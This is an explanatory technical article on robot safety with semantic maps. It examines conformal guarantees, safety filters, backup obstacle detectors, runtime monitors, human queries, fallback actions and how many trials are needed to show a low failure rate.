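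If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, the average error rate over $T$ checks is certain to be within $19/T$ of the target. After 190 checks it can still be as high as 20 per cent, and after 1,900 it is at most 11 per cent. The bound holds because a run of errors pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero, which makes the threshold infinite. The sets then contain every known label, so the next check can't fail. This would happen even if the embeddings were random numbers, so the bound is weak evidence of the map's quality.

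#### What the long-run bound promises

Those checks look back at cells the robot passed $\tau$ steps ago. For the cells around it now, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker bound on the share of steps with a semantic collision, averaged over a very long run:

$$\text{share of steps}\le\alpha+\tau\Delta+2\epsilon$$

The first term is the target error rate. The second accounts for late answers, where $\Delta$ is the most that the distribution of $S$ can change in one step, for example when the robot leaves a bedroom for a kitchen. The last term, $\epsilon$, allows for the overlap between one step's surroundings and the next. It counts twice because overlap affects both checking old cells and planning around new ones.

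With invented values of 10 steps for the delay $\tau$, 0.01 for $\Delta$ and 0.02 for $\epsilon$, the bound is $0.1+0.1+0.04=0.24$. With a delay of 100 steps, it would be above 1 and give no guarantee. In practice the delay hardly mattered, as between 10.0 and 10.9 per cent of test episodes ended in a semantic collision over delays from 0 to 100 steps, with no clear trend. This experimental result is encouraging, but it does not tighten the guarantee.

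Even a 10 per cent bound would be weak, because it applies to steps rather than whole trips. If each step had an independent 10 per cent chance of a semantic collision, only about one 50-step trip in 200 would avoid one. Errors could also cluster, because the bound limits only their average rate. For example, a robot could be wrong throughout the kitchen if it made no errors in the hall.

### How CoSMO performed

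The main test had 2,195 simulated episodes in MP3D, the collection of scanned buildings used in the object-search studies. In each one, the robot had to reach several objects in turn, and any semantic collision ended the episode. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Planner | Reached all targets, % | Semantic collision, % | Neither, % | Semantic collisions per success |
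|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 11.3 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 2.26 |
| Most likely label only | 18.4 | 13.1 | 68.5 | 0.71 |
| 50 cm around everything | 8.7 | 8.9 | 82.4 | 1.02 |
| CoSMO | 13.8 | 9.8 | 76.4 | 0.71 |
| CoSMO, all labels known at the start | 10.4 | 9.4 | 80.2 | 0.90 |
| CoSMO, with a detector as the expert | 16.5 | 10.5 | 73.0 | 0.64 |

CoSMO cut semantic collisions by 61.6 per cent compared with planning from geometry alone. The top-label planner achieved about four fifths of that reduction without conformal prediction, though some of its gain may come from using a different obstacle detector from the geometric planner. The calibrated sets account for the remaining drop in the semantic collision rate, from 13.1 to 9.8 per cent.

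CoSMO completed fewer trips than the top-label planner, and the two had the same number of semantic collisions per success. A household that sends the robot out again until the job is done would therefore see no fewer collisions with CoSMO, while a household where someone else takes over after a failed trip would see about a quarter fewer. The uniform 50 cm margin was safest per trip but much worse per success, because the robot often got stuck.

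The trade-off between semantic collisions and success depends on free floor space. In an open building, CoSMO reduced semantic collisions from 12.5 to 7.5 per cent, while success fell only from 14.5 to 14.0 per cent. In a cramped building, collisions fell from 26 to 23 per cent and success from 24.5 to 20 per cent.

The tests also involved no people, although the paper's introduction mentions keeping clear of a moving person. In the main test, only tables, cabinets, chests of drawers, showers and televisions had extra clearances, from 20 to 50 cm. The result therefore shows that a robot can keep half a metre from a table more often, but it provides little evidence that a robot can keep a safe distance from a toddler.

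The coverage target also had no visible effect on safety. In a smaller set of 330 episodes, semantic collisions occurred in 9.1 per cent of episodes with a coverage target of 20 per cent, 8.2 per cent with a target of 80 and 10.3 per cent with a target of 90. These rates differ by only a handful of episodes. If quadrupling the target made no measurable difference, something other than missing labels probably caused most of the remaining collisions.

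The choice of expert may matter more. In the main table, the expert was the simulator's ground truth in every row except the last, which used a detector called Grounding DINO. On the 330 episodes with an 80 per cent target, semantic collisions rose from 8.2 to 13.0 per cent with the detector. That is slightly worse than the top-label planner's 12.4 per cent, although the paper describes it as better. The detector version did do better than the top-label planner in the main test, which had far more episodes.

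Wang and colleagues also ran 30 trials with a four-legged robot in two rooms, with hazards such as a teddy bear, a cat and a comic book. The map's most likely label was right 58 per cent of the time, and the prediction sets contained the true label 91 per cent of the time, just above the 90 per cent target. Even so, only 14 trials succeeded, and 5 ended in a semantic collision, in which the robot broke a clearance.

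### When the set is empty

The dictionary starts empty, and a cell's set is empty whenever no known label lies within the threshold. When the set is empty, CoSMO adds no clearance and treats the cell as an ordinary obstacle. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover hazards the expert hasn't yet named.

The planner uses its smallest margin when a cell's set is empty. This is an odd default for a safety system, because an empty set is the closest the map comes to indicating an unknown object. The researchers note that giving empty cells the largest clearance would extend the proof to them. In tests, fallback margins of 20 and 50 cm made no consistent difference, and at most 6.5 per cent of semantic collisions happened before the expert had identified the hazard.

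Discovery was quick in those tests because there were only five hazards and the expert labelled everything near the robot at every step. But the expert looks only at cells within 0.6 m of the robot, which leaves at most 10 cm between discovering a hazard and entering a 50 cm clearance around it.

The larger fallback still wouldn't apply to an unknown object that resembles something harmless. If the dictionary contains "cushion" but not "cat", a sleeping cat's set may contain only "cushion". Because the set isn't empty, the cat would get the same clearance as a cushion.

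### Margins for position and size

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, apply conformal prediction to the geometric layer. Their robot detects chairs as 3D boxes, and the error score for a room is the distance by which every box must grow on each side to enclose all the real chairs, as seen from every sampled position in the room:

$$U_i=\min q \quad\text{such that}\quad A_i\subseteq B_{s,i}+\Delta_q \ \text{ for all positions } s$$

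$A_i$ is the space the real chairs occupy, $B_{s,i}$ is the space inside the boxes predicted from position $s$, and $\Delta_q$ means growing the boxes by $q$ on each side. A chair the detector misses completely gives a large score, because the neighbouring boxes must grow until they cover it.

Using about 400 calibration rooms and a target of 85 per cent, the researchers calculated a margin of 0.73 m based on the worst position. When they averaged over positions instead, the margin was only 0.02 m. In 30 real room layouts with four to eight chairs, the robot with the larger margin was safe in 90 per cent of trials. With the smaller margin, it mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

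A margin of 0.73 m turns a chair 50 cm wide into a block nearly 2 m wide, and eight such blocks would fill about half of the 8 by 8 m test room. The robot can still get through because it keeps only the overlap between its successive estimates. If every estimate encloses the chair, so does their overlap, which shrinks quickly as the robot sees the chair from new sides. But if a single estimate misses part of the chair, the overlap excludes that part, and the robot treats it as free space from then on. This can happen in the remaining 15 per cent of rooms.

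The guarantee holds only for obstacles that stay still, and the margin is the same whatever the obstacle is. A person sitting still would get the same 0.73 m as a chair, assuming the detector put a box around them. To keep the clearance required for a person, the robot would need calibrated label sets as well as calibrated boxes. If the boxes are right in 85 per cent of homes and the label sets in 90 per cent, both are right in at least 75 per cent, provided the developer calibrated both on similar homes.

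### Uncertainty without coverage

Other maps record their uncertainty without guaranteeing how often their estimates are right. *Probabilistic Scene Graphs* (Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues, 2026) stores a probability distribution over each object's position and extent instead of a single estimate. Each measured point counts as one unit of evidence, so an object glimpsed from far away stays uncertain until the robot has seen more of it. When the researchers removed this record of uncertainty, the average position error in a subway scene rose from 0.55 to 1.21 m, because a poor first view then counted as much as many good ones.

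The stated uncertainty can still be far too small to serve as a margin. For an object with a spread of 20 cm and 400 measured points, the formula gives a position uncertainty of $20/\sqrt{400}=1$ cm. If all 400 points come from the wall behind a glass tumbler, the error is the distance from the tumbler to the wall. A developer could correct for this with conformal prediction, by dividing each object's true position error by its stated uncertainty and then multiplying stated uncertainties by a high quantile of those ratios.

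This system still makes only a single estimate of each object's label and of whether the object exists. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. This limitation also affects the geometry, because the mapping software never matches two objects with different labels. A mug mislabeled as a bowl in one view can become two objects, each with low uncertainty about its position.

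*Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) adds uncertainty to the written descriptions in *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, the scene graph that keeps a history for each object. A vision-language model describes each object from about three views, and the software scores how much the descriptions disagree. In the simplest case, with two fluent descriptions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity $c$, the score is close to $\ln(1-c^2)$, which is −2.3 for a similarity of 0.95 and −0.3 for 0.5. Objects with high scores get up to two more views, and a language model merges the descriptions.

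This raised accuracy on descriptive questions from 71 to 76 per cent. The answers' average position error was still 38 m on outdoor routes of up to 1.64 km, so the memory is useful for recalling what the robot saw but far too coarse for setting clearances.

Under the paper's theorem, a view with a higher quality rating is at least as likely as a lower-rated one to reduce the disagreement score. This follows almost directly from an assumption that better views produce descriptions that agree more with the earlier ones. Although the title and abstract mention confidence and probabilistic guarantees, the theorem doesn't give the kind of guarantee that the conformal methods do. Descriptions can also agree more and still be wrong. In the paper's own example, a clearer view led the model to describe a bicycle rack as a telephone booth, and the score improved slightly.

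### Reading a guarantee before relying on it

The word "guarantee" covers quite different promises in these papers, and the percentages count different things.

| Work | What the guarantee is about | What the rate counts | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundarsingh and colleagues | Every label in the measured map, and a whole mission if the further assumptions hold | Environments | Unlisted, moving or unmeasured objects |
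| Wang and colleagues | Labels near the robot, and the clearances that depend on them | Steps, over a very long run | Hazards the expert hasn't named |
| Dixit and colleagues | Boxes that enclose every obstacle, and a trip without collisions | Environments | Moving obstacles, and what an obstacle is |
| Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone | Which extra view is likelier to reduce disagreement | Pairs of possible views | Whether a description or an answer is true |
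| Ali and colleagues | None; the map states its uncertainty about position and extent | – | Labels and existence |

If a 90 per cent guarantee counts homes rather than trips, around 900 or more of 1,000 homes should have complete label sets on every route. The guarantee doesn't cover the other homes, and a robot in one of them might give the same armchair and its occupant too little room every day. Errors can therefore recur in some homes instead of affecting one trip in ten for every robot.

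Raising the rate to 99.9 per cent would require at least 999 homes with every object labelled. The developer would also have to rerun the mapping software on all of them after any update that changes its errors, because the old scores apply only to the previous version.

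## Limiting the robot's actions when the map may be wrong

Even with well-calibrated margins, the map will lack an object's true label in some homes, and the robot gets no warning when this happens. Developers therefore add safeguards that limit the robot's actions, such as a filter on its commands or a detector that stops it for anything solid. How well these safeguards work depends largely on how much they share with the map. For example, a filter that uses the map's labels to set clearances will also use the wrong labels.

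### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors and changes each command as little as possible to keep the robot within stated limits. Most filters use a control barrier function, a quantity $h(x)$ that depends on the robot's state $x$ and must not become negative. If the limit is a minimum distance from an object, $h$ is the robot's current distance from the object minus that minimum.

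Intervening only when $h$ reaches zero would be too late, because a moving robot needs time to stop. The filter therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

The gain $\gamma$ determines how boldly the robot may approach. As $h$ shrinks, the robot has to slow down, and at zero it may not come any closer. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, which Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, write in essentially this form:

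$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma h(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the planner's command, and $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the closest command that meets the condition.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a stationary object 1.0 m away, with a gain of 1 per second. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so the speed limit is the gain multiplied by $h$. The limit is 0.2 m/s if the map labels the object as a person, with a clearance of 0.8 m, and 0.9 m/s if it labels the object as a sofa, with a clearance of 0.1 m. If the planner commands 0.6 m/s, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s for the person and leaves it unchanged for the sofa. Even when the filter works as designed, mislabelling a person as a sofa makes the speed limit 4.5 times as high.

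If the robot kept to the speed limit for a sofa, it would enter the person's clearance after a quarter of a second and be 43 cm from the person after one second. If the map then corrected the label, $h$ would drop to −0.37 m and the filter would command the robot to back away at 0.37 m/s, which it couldn't do with a wall behind it. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a safe position, and correcting the label can make its current position unsafe immediately. A correction made earlier, at 3 m, would matter much less because it would only lower the speed limit from 2.9 to 2.2 m/s.

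### Rules that geometry can't show

A purely geometric filter allows a robot arm to carry a cup of water over a laptop because nothing collides. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues from Angela Schoellig's group at the Technical University of Munich built a filter that prevents such motions using rules it gets from a language model (*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, 2024).

The software builds an object map from 50 to 200 depth images, much as *ConceptGraphs* does. It labels each object with the closest match among the 200 categories of a standard dataset. It then queries GPT-4o about each object in relation to what the arm is holding. Based on the answers, the software can forbid any of 12 spatial relations (such as above, under or around), require extra caution, or restrict rotation. For example, if the arm is holding a cup of water near a laptop, it must not move above the laptop, must approach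 it slowly and must keep the cup upright.

To enforce "not above the laptop", the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around both. A function $g$ equals 1 on the surface of this shape and is larger outside it, so $h=g-1$ is a control barrier function. For caution, the software divides the right-hand side of the filter's condition by four, for example from $-h^2$ in one demonstration to $-h^2/4$, so the arm may approach only a quarter as fast. The optimisation penalises tilting the cup rather than strictly forbidding it, because another strict limit might leave the filter without any permissible command.

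The wording of the questions made a large difference. On a test set of more than 50 rules, asking for all the rules at once produced 78 per cent of the necessary ones, and 29 per cent of the rules it produced were correct. Asking about one relation at a time raised these figures to 99 and 60 per cent. Two in five rules were still unnecessary, which restricts the arm's movement but is a much smaller problem than a missing rule. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the 99 per cent figure may be lower for new objects.

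In the main experiment, people steered a real arm by remote control, and the researchers compared three versions of the filter on 40 trajectories each. The table gives the average share of time the arm broke any limit, including collision and joint-angle limits.

| Objects on the table | Object in the gripper | No filter, % | Geometric filter, % | Semantic filter, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11 | 0 | 0 |
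| Books | Cup of water | 70 | 65 | 0 |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65 | 51 | 0 |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59 | 42 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49 | 31 | 0 |

The filter ran 45 times a second. It also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. In a user study, people worked faster with the filter, moving 132 bottles an hour compared with 120 without it, and the share of time in violation fell from 5 per cent to zero.

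The zeros in the table count only violations of the rules that Brunke and colleagues' system derived from the map. If the map had labelled the laptop as a tray, the language model might have supplied no rule about water, the cup could have passed over the keyboard, and the count would still be zero. The experiment is good evidence that the filter enforces the rules it receives, but it didn't test what happens when the map is wrong. The guarantee also requires that nothing in the scene moves except what the arm moves, and that the shapes used for the arm, the object it holds and everything on the table are correct.

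### Later semantic filters

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that nobody can list every common-sense rule in advance. Several newer systems therefore infer rules from the scene or let the user add them.

In Ravichandran and colleagues' system, a vision-language model looks at the camera images while the robot drives and names areas that are on, near, around or between things the robot should avoid. "Between" is especially useful because it lets the system treat a row of traffic cones as a barrier. In 30 simulated tasks, a controller was set to steer the robot into places such as a coned-off area or the grass beside a pavement. A filter based on the named areas stopped the robot in 28 of them. When the filter instead used rules that a language model had written before the trip, it stopped the robot in 5 tasks, and with geometry alone it stopped the robot in none.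 On a real Spot robot, the full system prevented 13 of 15 unsafe trips and completed 13 of 15 safe ones.

The researchers guarantee that at least 90 per cent of trips stay out of unsafe areas, provided that the detection rate on 100 test images also holds in the new building. The guarantee also assumes that the area within 4 m of the starting point is safe. The vision-language model needed 4.1 seconds per answer, and a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 4.1 m in that time, slightly more than the assumed safe distance. In some failures the model recognised the hazard, but too late. A slower model with extra reasoning took 26.6 seconds and was less accurate.

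In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) let the user state the rules, such as "avoid the swimming pool" or "move slowly on the carpet". In simulation, the robot stayed out of forbidden areas such as pools and rugs in every run, compared with 25 per cent of runs with a geometric filter. With vague instructions, such as being extra careful near stairs, the robot broke none of the limits but reached its goal in only 60 per cent of runs. An earlier system made its forbidden areas too large and ran out of time in 45 per cent of the runs that had them.

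Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, criticise the Munich filter for ignoring things that shield an object. If a shelf stands between the cup and the laptop, spilled water lands on the shelf. Their model rates the danger in each of six directions from 0 to 1. The software multiplies the rating by the straight-line distance to the object divided by the shortest path around obstacles, and turns the result $u$ into a cost:

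$$\phi(u)=50u+(10^6-50)\,u^{200}$$

A rating of 0.90 gives a penalty of 45, 0.95 gives 83 and 0.99 gives about 134,000, before a further reduction for distance. A difference of a few hundredths in the model's rating can therefore determine whether the planner treats an area as slightly undesirable or almost forbidden. An obstacle that makes the path 10 per cent longer lowers a rating of 0.99 to 0.90, and a phantom obstacle in the map would have the same effect as a real shelf. The comparison trajectories used object positions from a simulator and labels that the researchers assigned by hand, so they don't show how often phantom obstacles would change the ratings.

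Some hazards don't exist yet when the robot sees the scene. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to predict them, for example when a loose ceiling fixture might fall. At every step, a filter checks that the robot could still make a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and end up somewhere it can safely remain. In simulation, 99.3 per cent of episodes were safe, compared with 43.3 per cent for a similar filter that used only objects' current positions. If a prediction is missing or invalid, the software treats the whole floor as potentially occupied, which is a better default than the minimal margin CoSMO uses when a label is missing. But the method covers only objects on a list supplied to it, so it can't protect against a fixture missing from the map.

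Developers have also added filters to vision-language-action models, for example in *VLSA* (2025). An arm has to touch the object it is fetching, so the filter must not treat that object as an obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the target from the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image its next action depends on. This avoids a separate search for the target, but the filter can then repeat the model's mistakes. If the model reaches for a banana when the user asked for an orange, the filter may allow the arm to touch the banana.

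### Stopping for anything solid

A second obstacle detector that ignores labels can catch things the main software has missed or misidentified. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) added one to the open-source driving software Apollo. It uses lidar and a fixed geometric procedure with no neural network. For each direction, the detector starts at a point on the ground and works upwards through the lidar points. If the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks an obstacle. When the main software has not detected an object there and the car could hit the obstacle before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

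Because the procedure is simple, the researchers could calculate the smallest obstacle it is certain to detect at each distance, and from that a safe speed:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL$$

Here $a$ is the braking deceleration, $L$ the computing delay and $D$ the distance available for stopping. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 m high, the speed limit in the simulation was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), at which a car needs about 21 m to stop. At 55 mph (89 km/h) it needs about 41 m under the same assumptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover freeway speeds with that sensor.

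On recorded drives from 16 clear-weather scenes, the detector covered all 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk. An automatic check initially rejected 163 of them, but the researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate reference labels and 10 to one vehicle that the software had split in two. Many of the 7,565 are the same objects in successive frames, so they are weaker evidence than that many separate objects would be. In simulation, the researchers deleted obstacles from the main software's output. At speeds below the limit, the car did as well as one that braked from the start.

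The proof covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a car or pedestrian approaching the vehicle. It also doesn't limit false alarms. The lidar can miss transparent and very dark surfaces, and it can fail in bad weather. According to Bansal and colleagues, haze reduces its range about tenfold and dense fog about a hundredfold. A range of 10 m would lower the safe speed to about 12 m/s. A range of 1 m would make the method useless, because the lowest beam in the simulation first met the ground 3.9 m away. The beams were also about 1.3 degrees apart on average, or 23 cm at a distance of 10 m, so the lidar could miss a thin chain hanging between two of them.

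The detector also misses hazards that don't rise above the road, such as flood water and drop-offs. In a coned-off lane, it would stop the car for a cone directly ahead but would let it drive between two cones. Adding this detector to Waymo's cars might have helped with the gates, but probably not with the floods or lane closures.

Stopping for every solid object also hinders robots that have to push through grass or curtains. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the design, reduces the number of full stops. Its safety layer reports to the main software which limit the plan broke and requests another plan. The car brakes only if the second plan also fails the check. The safety layer may also use lane boundaries from a neural network, provided that lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. Even then, sun glare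 could disrupt both at once. In a work zone, the lane detector might follow the old paint, which would give the safety layer wrong information about where the car is going.

Smaller robots use similar checks. The one in *LiCS* (2024) looks for obstacles directly ahead and can slow the robot, turn it on the spot or stop it. It can use lidar or the planner's costmap, but if a label has removed a curtain from the costmap, a check that reads the costmap will miss the curtain too. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) avoids this by steering a drone using only the latest lidar scan. A rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) also bases its safety checks only on lidar, but discards every point above its own height of 50 cm. This is sensible when the rover is unloaded, but dangerous when it carries a tall box, because the checks would miss overhead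 obstacles that the box could hit.

The robotaxi company Zoox describes an independent collision checker in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). The checker has its own perception software and can reject the main system's planned path, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Monitors that raise an alarm

A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs and signals when its outputs should not be trusted. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines it in general terms as a monitor that scores how much the robot's observations and actions so far differ from those of successful attempts, and sounds an alarm when the score first exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but causes more false alarms.

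Most recent robot tests measure whether a monitor detects a failing attempt, not whether it detects an unfamiliar scene. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a robot policy's internal signals to detect failures. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tracks a task's progress and starts a prepared recovery routine when something goes wrong.

| Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Speed |
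|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, real robot at a stove | 8 of 11 | 1 in 8 successful attempts | Median of 2 s before the operator stopped the attempt |
| *RoboMonitor*, real robot packing reels | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials | About 0.2 s per calculation |
| *RoboMonitor*, simulated toolbox sorting | 11 of 12 | None in 40 trials | About 0.2 s per calculation |

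With so few attempts, the true detection rate at the stove could be anywhere from about 40 to 94 per cent. The reel-packing robot recovered from 13 of its 18 failures and completed 35 of its 40 trials, so a monitor can be useful even if it misses some failures.

*ReAP* (2026) scores monitors partly by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful attempts without an alarm. The stove monitor would score 80 per cent. When failures are rare, a monitor can score well on this average even if most of its alarms are false. If 5 of a robot's 100 daily tasks go wrong, a monitor with the same rates as the stove monitor would raise about 16 alarms a day, 12 of them false. A household would probably soon ignore it.

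Test scores can also mislead because failed attempts tend to last longer than successful ones, so a monitor whose score simply rises with time will look excellent. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites an example from *RESCUE* (2026) in which a count of the robot's batches of movements separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When the evaluation controlled for early exposure, another monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. Buyers should ask how well a monitor does when it has watched successes and failures for the same length of time.

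*RESCUE* also argues for testing each alarm together with the action it triggers. This makes sense because even a correct alarm is useless if it comes after the glass has left the gripper.

A wrong map may not trigger these monitors. Sentinel, a monitor in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks for erratic movements and lack of progress. A robot that smoothly picks up the wrong medicine and delivers it on time shows neither. According to the thesis, these two categories may not cover every failure, and combining detectors can increase false alarms. To detect the wrong medicine, the robot has to check the object itself, for example by reading the name on the packet.

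### Asking a person

A robot that is unsure can ask a person, but every question takes time and attention. As a simple rule, it should ask when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, exceeds the inconvenience of the question. Suppose the inconvenience is 1 unit and the person always answers correctly. If bringing the wrong toy does 5 units of harm, the robot should ask when its chance of error is above 20 per cent. If bringing the wrong medicine does 500 units of harm, it should ask when that chance is above 0.2 per cent. No current map can reliably distinguish an error rate of 0.2 per cent from one of 2 per cent, so it is simpler for the robot to ask every time it handles medicine.

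The robot doesn't need to ask about a doubtful label if the answer wouldn't change its action. For example, it doesn't need to ask whether an object is a "sofa" or an "armchair" if those are the only labels in the prediction set and both have the same clearance.

There is little evidence on how often robots would need to ask the user questions. In one test by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4o translated 12 safety instructions into limits for the robot, five times each. It got 52 of the 60 translations right and asked the user for clarification in the other 8. At that rate, a user who gave ten such instructions a day would face one or two questions, which seems tolerable. These questions were only about what the user meant, though, and a robot that also asked about every doubtful object in a cluttered kitchen would ask far more.

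People also make mistakes when they answer the robot's questions. Someone who has approved fifty correct guesses may approve the next one without looking. A remote helper who sees only the robot's camera image may miss the same glass tumbler the robot missed. The robot also can't ask about an object it hasn't detected. The Next Web reports that Zoox's remote staff suggest routes but never drive the car, and that the company includes their possible mistakes in its risk estimate.

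A fleet's requests for help can also arrive all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Waymo said afterwards that this had created a backlog and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few people to handle a surge like this.

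### Choosing a fallback action

Once a filter, monitor or person has ruled out continuing, what the robot should do instead depends on the type of robot and what it is doing at the time.

| Action | Slow indoor robot | Car on a freeway | Arm holding hot tea over a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Usually safe, unless it blocks an exit | Other cars may hit it from behind | The tea stays over the person |
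| Slow down | Gives the sensors more time | Helps briefly, but a large speed difference is dangerous | Keeps the tea there for longer |
| Go back the same way | Usually possible | Not possible | Often best, if the person hasn't moved |
| Go to a safer place | Moves out of the doorway | Pulls onto the shoulder, if it is clear | Puts the tea on a table |
| Wait for a person's advice | Works well | Works once the car is off the road | Works once the tea is on the table |

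An indoor robot driving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops within 13 cm, and an unnecessary stop delays it by a few seconds. This is why many research robots simply stop when the map may be wrong, and why their safety records are poor evidence of how safe faster machines are.

A car that stops in a freeway lane becomes an obstacle. A driver following at 55 mph, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², needs about 80 m to stop, and may not have that much if a truck in between hides the stopped car until the last moment. The plan that Zoox (2025) filed in Texas for test cars calls for a safe stop, or a takeover by the operator on board, in an unknown situation. A safe stop may mean stopping in place on a quiet street, but on a freeway it usually means reaching the shoulder first, so the car must perceive the next lane and the shoulder correctly when its perception is in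 doubt.

Moving to a safer place can also be the wrong fallback when the software's interpretation of events is wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her forward. Staying where it was would have been much safer.

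Stopping a robot arm isn't always safe. If the arm freezes with a cup of tea over somebody's lap, the tea can still spill when the person stands up or the grip slips. If the gripper needs power to hold on, an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it drop the cup. The backup test that Kim and colleagues use for a walking robot could be adapted to require the arm to end with the cup on a stable surface. Before each movement, the arm would check that it could still get the cup there without passing over anyone. If it couldn't, it should leave the cup on the table and ask the person to move or take the tea themselves.

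## Testing the system and making the case for its safety

Margins, filters and monitors each remove some risk, but anyone approving a robot needs to know how often the whole system still fails. The direct way to measure this is to run the robot many times and count the failures, which takes far more runs than most robot studies include.

### What a clean record proves

If a robot fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. When that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so the tester can rule out that failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open is

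$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible, % |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 |
| 20 | 13.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 |

A robot that completes 30 trials without a failure could still fail almost one time in ten. For larger numbers of trials, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of testing, or about six working weeks. A robot that fetches eight things a day and fails 0.1 per cent of the time fails about once every four months. A thousand such robots have about eight failures a day between them, which is acceptable if they drop socks but not if they spill hot tea on people.

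A single failure sharply increases the number of trials needed. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent at the looser confidence level of 90 per cent, a tester needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three, according to *CORE-RL* (2026). The developer cannot fix the cause of a failure and then discard that trial, because the repaired software is a new system and its trials must be counted from zero.

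Robot studies are much smaller than this. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on vision-language-action models and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, its true success rate could be from 40 to 89 per cent. With 14 of 20, the range is 48 to 86 per cent. Comparing two robots is even harder. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a difference between 60 and 70 per cent success over 20 trials may be due to chance. Mapping studies can be even smaller. The results in *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* come from one simulated run in one room, in which the robot reached 12 of 16 exploration goals.

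Even large trial counts can mislead, because trials are often not independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory where each job starts from whatever state the last one left, the recommended unit for statistics is the whole run, not the job. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects instead of attempts. A standard correction for trials that come in groups of $m$ is

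$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Suppose a robot makes 300 clean grasps, 30 in each of ten homes, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The 300 grasps are then worth about 44 independent ones, and the highest failure rate still possible is 6.6 per cent instead of 1 per cent. That correlation is only a guess. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, the times a robot took to move successive items in the same episode had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71.

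### From recordings to a limited release

No developer can afford thousands of real trials for every software version. It makes sense to find most problems with cheap tests first, then use expensive tests for what the cheap ones can't show.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often the map makes each kind of error | What the robot would have seen on another route |
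| Simulation with inserted errors | Which errors lead to harm | Errors that nobody thought to insert |
| Closed-loop trials | Whether the real robot copes with its own errors | Rare events, and errors away from the route |
| Supervised use | Real requests in real homes | What would have happened without the supervisor |
| Limited release | Rare events and slow changes | Homes unlike the first ones, and harm that nobody reports |

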